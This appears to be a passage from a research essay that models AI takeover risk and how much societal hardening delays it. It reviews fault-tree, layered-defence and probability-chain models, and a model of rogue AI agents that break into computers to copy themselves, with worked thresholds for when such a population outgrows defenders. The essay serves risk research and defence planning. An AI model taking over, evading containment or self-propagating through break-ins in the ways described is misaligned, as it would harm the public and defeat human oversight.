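The ranking reverses in the last row, where people respond in three months on average. They would almost certainly succeed in the moderate case even without hardening, so hardening adds little there. An early warning can also reverse the ranking. If people take 12 months on average to respond, hardening helps less in the moderate case than in the fast one when the moderate case's warning comes more than about 18 months before AI reaches the old threshold.

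### Simplifications in the formula

The formula assumes that an AI takes over as soon as it reaches the threshold. But an AI at the 10% threshold would usually fail, and one at the 50% threshold might wait for better odds, which would give people more time to respond. A fuller model would add up the chance of a successful attempt month by month.

The exponential distribution also implies that every response finishes eventually. Climate change, an example Carlsmith uses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is a discouraging counterexample. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. If 30% of warnings never led to an effective response, the gains in the first row of the table would fall to 11 and 19 points.

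W may also depend on hardening, because good defences can deter the early attempts that would have served as warnings. If hardening delayed the warning by six months in the moderate case, the gain would fall from 28 points to 22. A delay of the full 16.6 months would eliminate the gain.

If the fast and moderate takeoff cases are equally likely, the expected gain is the average of their two gains, or 22 points. Averaging the inputs first (a W of 7.5 months and a D of 9.7) gives 30 points, which is too high.

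### Models that leave out time

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram that nuclear engineers use to trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. In the tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible, someone builds an AI that can improve itself, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Barrett and Baum treated each condition as true or false because they thought that estimating the probabilities properly would take much more research.

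Societal hardening would belong under containment, but the model leaves it out. Its containment measures include restrictions built into the AI and other AIs that keep it in check. According to a footnote, the model does not cover containment by the rest of society as a way to reduce risk. The closest measure in the model is enhancing human abilities, for example with brain–computer interfaces, so that people can keep up with AI. In the tree diagram this helps only in a soft takeoff, because the model defines a hard one as too fast for people to intervene. The tree gives no durations for either kind of takeoff, so nobody could use it to work out how much an extra 2.8 months would help.

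Anyone assigning probabilities in this model would also have to decide whether containment fails when either of its two parts fails or only when both do. Barrett and Baum write that it fails if limits on takeoff fail or if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence implies that both must fail. If each part had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 75% of the time on the first reading and 25% on the second.

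Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a simple product of probabilities. A risk has to get past prevention (with probability c), then past the response that should stop it from becoming a global catastrophe (g), then past the resilience that should let survivors rebuild (e). The chance of extinction is therefore:

p = c × g × e

Halving any of the three halves p, so they advise asking which one people can halve most often.

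This rule works well with the response formula if g is the chance that a response comes too late. When responses are exponential and average 12 months, every 8.3 months of extra time halves g, however long the original window was. The 16.6 months in the moderate case would cut g to a quarter, while the 2.8 months in the fast case would cut it by about a fifth. A government that expected a fast takeoff might therefore do better to spend its money on prevention, including alignment. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reason similarly about large asteroids. Once one has hit, little could stop a global catastrophe, so they favour deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food supplies for afterwards.

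Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model time. They do note that a very fast risk leaves little opportunity to respond, and that what counts as fast depends on how quickly people can act. They also leave out interactions between the layers. Hardening can affect more than one layer, since it may deter an attempt as well as slow it. Their resilience layer would help much less against a takeover than against extinction, because survivors in a remote shelter could keep humanity alive while the AI stayed in control.

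Carlsmith's report assigns a probability to each step on the way to an AI catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, yet still attractive to use | 40% |
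| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith published these figures in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced so much since then that the first two steps now look close to certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10%.

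Hardening would mainly affect whether a trillion dollars of damage leads to humanity permanently losing power. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at 40%. He accepts that an AI's success depends on its opposition as well as on the AI itself, but his estimate is a single judgement that already includes whatever defences he expected, so we can't tell from it how much further defences would help. If they halved the 40%, his estimate of the total risk would fall from 10% to 5%.

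The benefit would be smaller if hardening worked only in slow takeoffs. Suppose the 40% is an average of 60% in a fast takeoff and 20% in a slow one, each equally likely. Halving only the slow-takeoff figure would lower the average to 35% and the total to 8.6%.

Carlsmith warns against relying on his numbers. Multiplying his estimates for the steps gives about 1% at the low end and about 40% at the high end. People may also underestimate how closely the steps are connected, and splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product.

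### Models that include defence

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, come closest to a threshold that depends on defence. They model a population of rogue agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each round, an agent succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same round, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because defenders detect them or their computing budgets run out. The population grows only if:

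q > μ / κ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each success adds two agents and that the population loses 20% of its members per round. Agents need a success rate above 10% for the population to grow. If better detection doubled the losses to 40%, they would need a rate above 20%. Agents that succeed 30% of the time would pass either threshold, but the better detection would halve their growth rate. In this model, the same measure can therefore raise the threshold and gain time against agents already above it.

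Collaboration adds a second threshold, for the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching choices, where each further step multiplies the work. A larger group can search further, though with diminishing returns. Suppose 100 cooperating agents succeed 5% of the time, and each tenfold increase in their number cuts the failure rate by about a fifth. The population would then grow by itself above a critical size and shrink below it. That size would be about 170 agents at 20% losses and about 560 at 40% losses.

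A company could therefore push its agents over this threshold by running more of them, without training a better model. Tests on a small group might give no warning. Crawley and Tanaka propose gradually increasing the number of agents in a controlled environment while measuring how their hacking ability grows.

They call their model a toy theory and do not intend it for precise predictions. It assumes that agents never run short of computers to take over and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour the agents. The model does not extend to a takeover, and a growing population of agents might still be unable to control a government. It also keeps the loss rate constant, so it does not include people noticing the problem and organising a stronger response.

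*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a contest between attackers who use AI agents and defenders of the financial system. Prevention slows the growth of the attackers' capability by a factor of e^(−θP), where P is the amount of prevention and θ is its strength. If θP is 0.7, growth slows by about half. Attackers also weaken prevention by opening new ways in, so a fixed amount of it only delays an attack. However, an action that defenders have made completely unavailable stays blocked at any level of capability. The assumption that prevention slows the growth of capability suits criminals better than a frontier AI. Criminals have less reason to improve when there are fewer targets, but a frontier AI becomes more capable mainly because its developer keeps training it.

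Resilience can also decline. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its example, AI replaces so many workers that people can no longer afford what they need to survive. H, the measure of hardening, would fall in this scenario, but the model is a flowchart and doesn't specify how fast. Gruetzemacher gives no probabilities either, and he leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although they largely determine W.

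Models of human attackers who use AI are more quantitative. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that the best AI of the time increased the risk in seven of them. It advises against using its exact figures to make decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has no agreed best method and that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Methods from nuclear safety assume that engineers can list the possible failures in advance, which is difficult for general-purpose AI and impossible for a takeover plan that nobody has thought of.

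None of these models makes the takeover threshold depend on hardening. Google DeepMind researchers do expect the capability thresholds they use for misuse to change as society's infrastructure adapts (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the intelligence needed for a decisive strategic advantage as an open question, but for a national AI project rather than a rogue AI.

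### The inputs that matter most

The biggest gap is probably the number of doublings that each defence adds. In the moderate case, half a doubling raises the chance of responding in time by about 9 percentage points, two doublings by 21 and five by 28. Ten doublings add only about two points more than five. So it matters much more whether a realistic programme of defences would add half a doubling or two doublings than whether an enormous one would add five or ten.

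Researchers could measure this for software by running models of different ability against the same network at several levels of security. Measuring it for a whole country is much harder. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* includes a trial on Australia but does not attempt an overall score, and it reports that the adequacy of the country's resilience was difficult to judge without an agreed standard. Even a good score would not show how much more capable an AI would have to be to take over.

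The correlation between routes can change the result just as much. Suppose five routes start at the same threshold, and hardening has an 80% chance of adding five doublings to the threshold on each and otherwise adds nothing. The overall threshold rises only if hardening works on every route. If the failures are independent, the chance is 33%, and the expected gain in the moderate case is about 9 points. If the defences all work or all fail together, the chance is 80% and the expected gain is 22 points.

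Correlation has the opposite effect on defences that protect the same route, because they back each other up less if they share a flaw. A model therefore has to represent both kinds of correlation. Jackson and colleagues point out that simpler risk models often treat variables as independent, whereas Bayesian networks can represent such correlations by linking each event to the ones that affect its probability. But experts would still have to supply the probabilities, and they find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

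The date of the first warning is the other large unknown. The next table varies that date and keeps the other inputs of the moderate case fixed, with a 12-month average response and no fixed delay.

| When the first usable warning comes | Gain from hardening |
|---|---|
| 24 months before AI reaches the old threshold | 10 points |
| 12 months before | 28 |
| At the same time | 75 |
| 6 months after | 59 |
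| 12 months after | 32 |
| 17 months after | 0 |

Hardening helps most when the warning comes just as an AI would otherwise have become able to take over, because without hardening people would have no time to respond. It is less necessary if the warning comes much earlier, and useless if the warning comes much later.

If the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts as the first usable warning, W depends on when AI reaches the old threshold. Christiano's estimate of 6 to 12 months from November would make W about 10 to 16 months, and the gain from hardening would be 20 to 33 points. Ord's median of 2038 would make W more than 11 years, and the formula then gives almost no gain because it assumes that people would have finished responding long before. But people could also lose interest in a warning over 11 years, and an exponential distribution does not allow for that.
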